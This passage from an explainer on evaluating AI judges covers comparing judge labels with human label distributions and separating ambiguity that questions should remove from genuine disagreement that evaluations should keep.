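- **Several labels remain reasonable.** Collect response sets from both people and judges. For each label, compare the share of people who include it with the share of the judge's repeated runs that include it, then average the squared differences.
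- **Forced labels already exist.** Collect both kinds of rating for a small sample and use them to estimate the missing response sets. In the experiments, 100 items worked almost as well as complete data.
- **Only forced labels are available.** Compare the full distribution of human labels with the judge's distribution instead of reducing each to a majority label. This worked nearly as well as response sets until the assumed share of raters who would also accept the positive label reached about 20% to 30%.

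Response sets can require more effort from raters, and the method works only with a fixed list of labels, not with a continuous score.

### Ambiguity to remove and disagreement to keep

Suppose a question asks for a company's profit in 2025. The reference gives operating profit, and the candidate answer correctly gives net profit. One judge accepts the answer because the question didn't say which profit it meant, and another rejects it because the figures differ. The question's author wanted operating profit. If the word "operating" is added to the question and the models answer it again, both judges can apply the intended standard.

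Suppose someone asks what to do about an 84-year-old father who still drives after two minor accidents. One reply advises the family to take away his keys, while the other suggests a driving test and leaves the decision to him. Thoughtful people can disagree about how to weigh his independence against the risk to others. If the reference tells the family to take the keys, judges that follow it will all prefer the first reply. Whoever wrote the reference has then settled the question for all of them, and their verdicts no longer show that people disagree about it.

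One way to tell such cases apart is to give the missing information to the people who disagreed. In the profit example, they should accept that the information settles the question. In the driving example, some will follow the reference but still think the other reply was just as good.

An organization may still need a single answer to the second kind of question. A road-safety charity could reasonably require its chatbot to recommend that the father stop driving. The prompt should then present this as the charity's policy, and the judge's accuracy will measure how well it applies that policy. Without a policy, the judge can mark each reply as reasonable or unreasonable, and researchers can count an error only when careful human raters would reject the judge's label.
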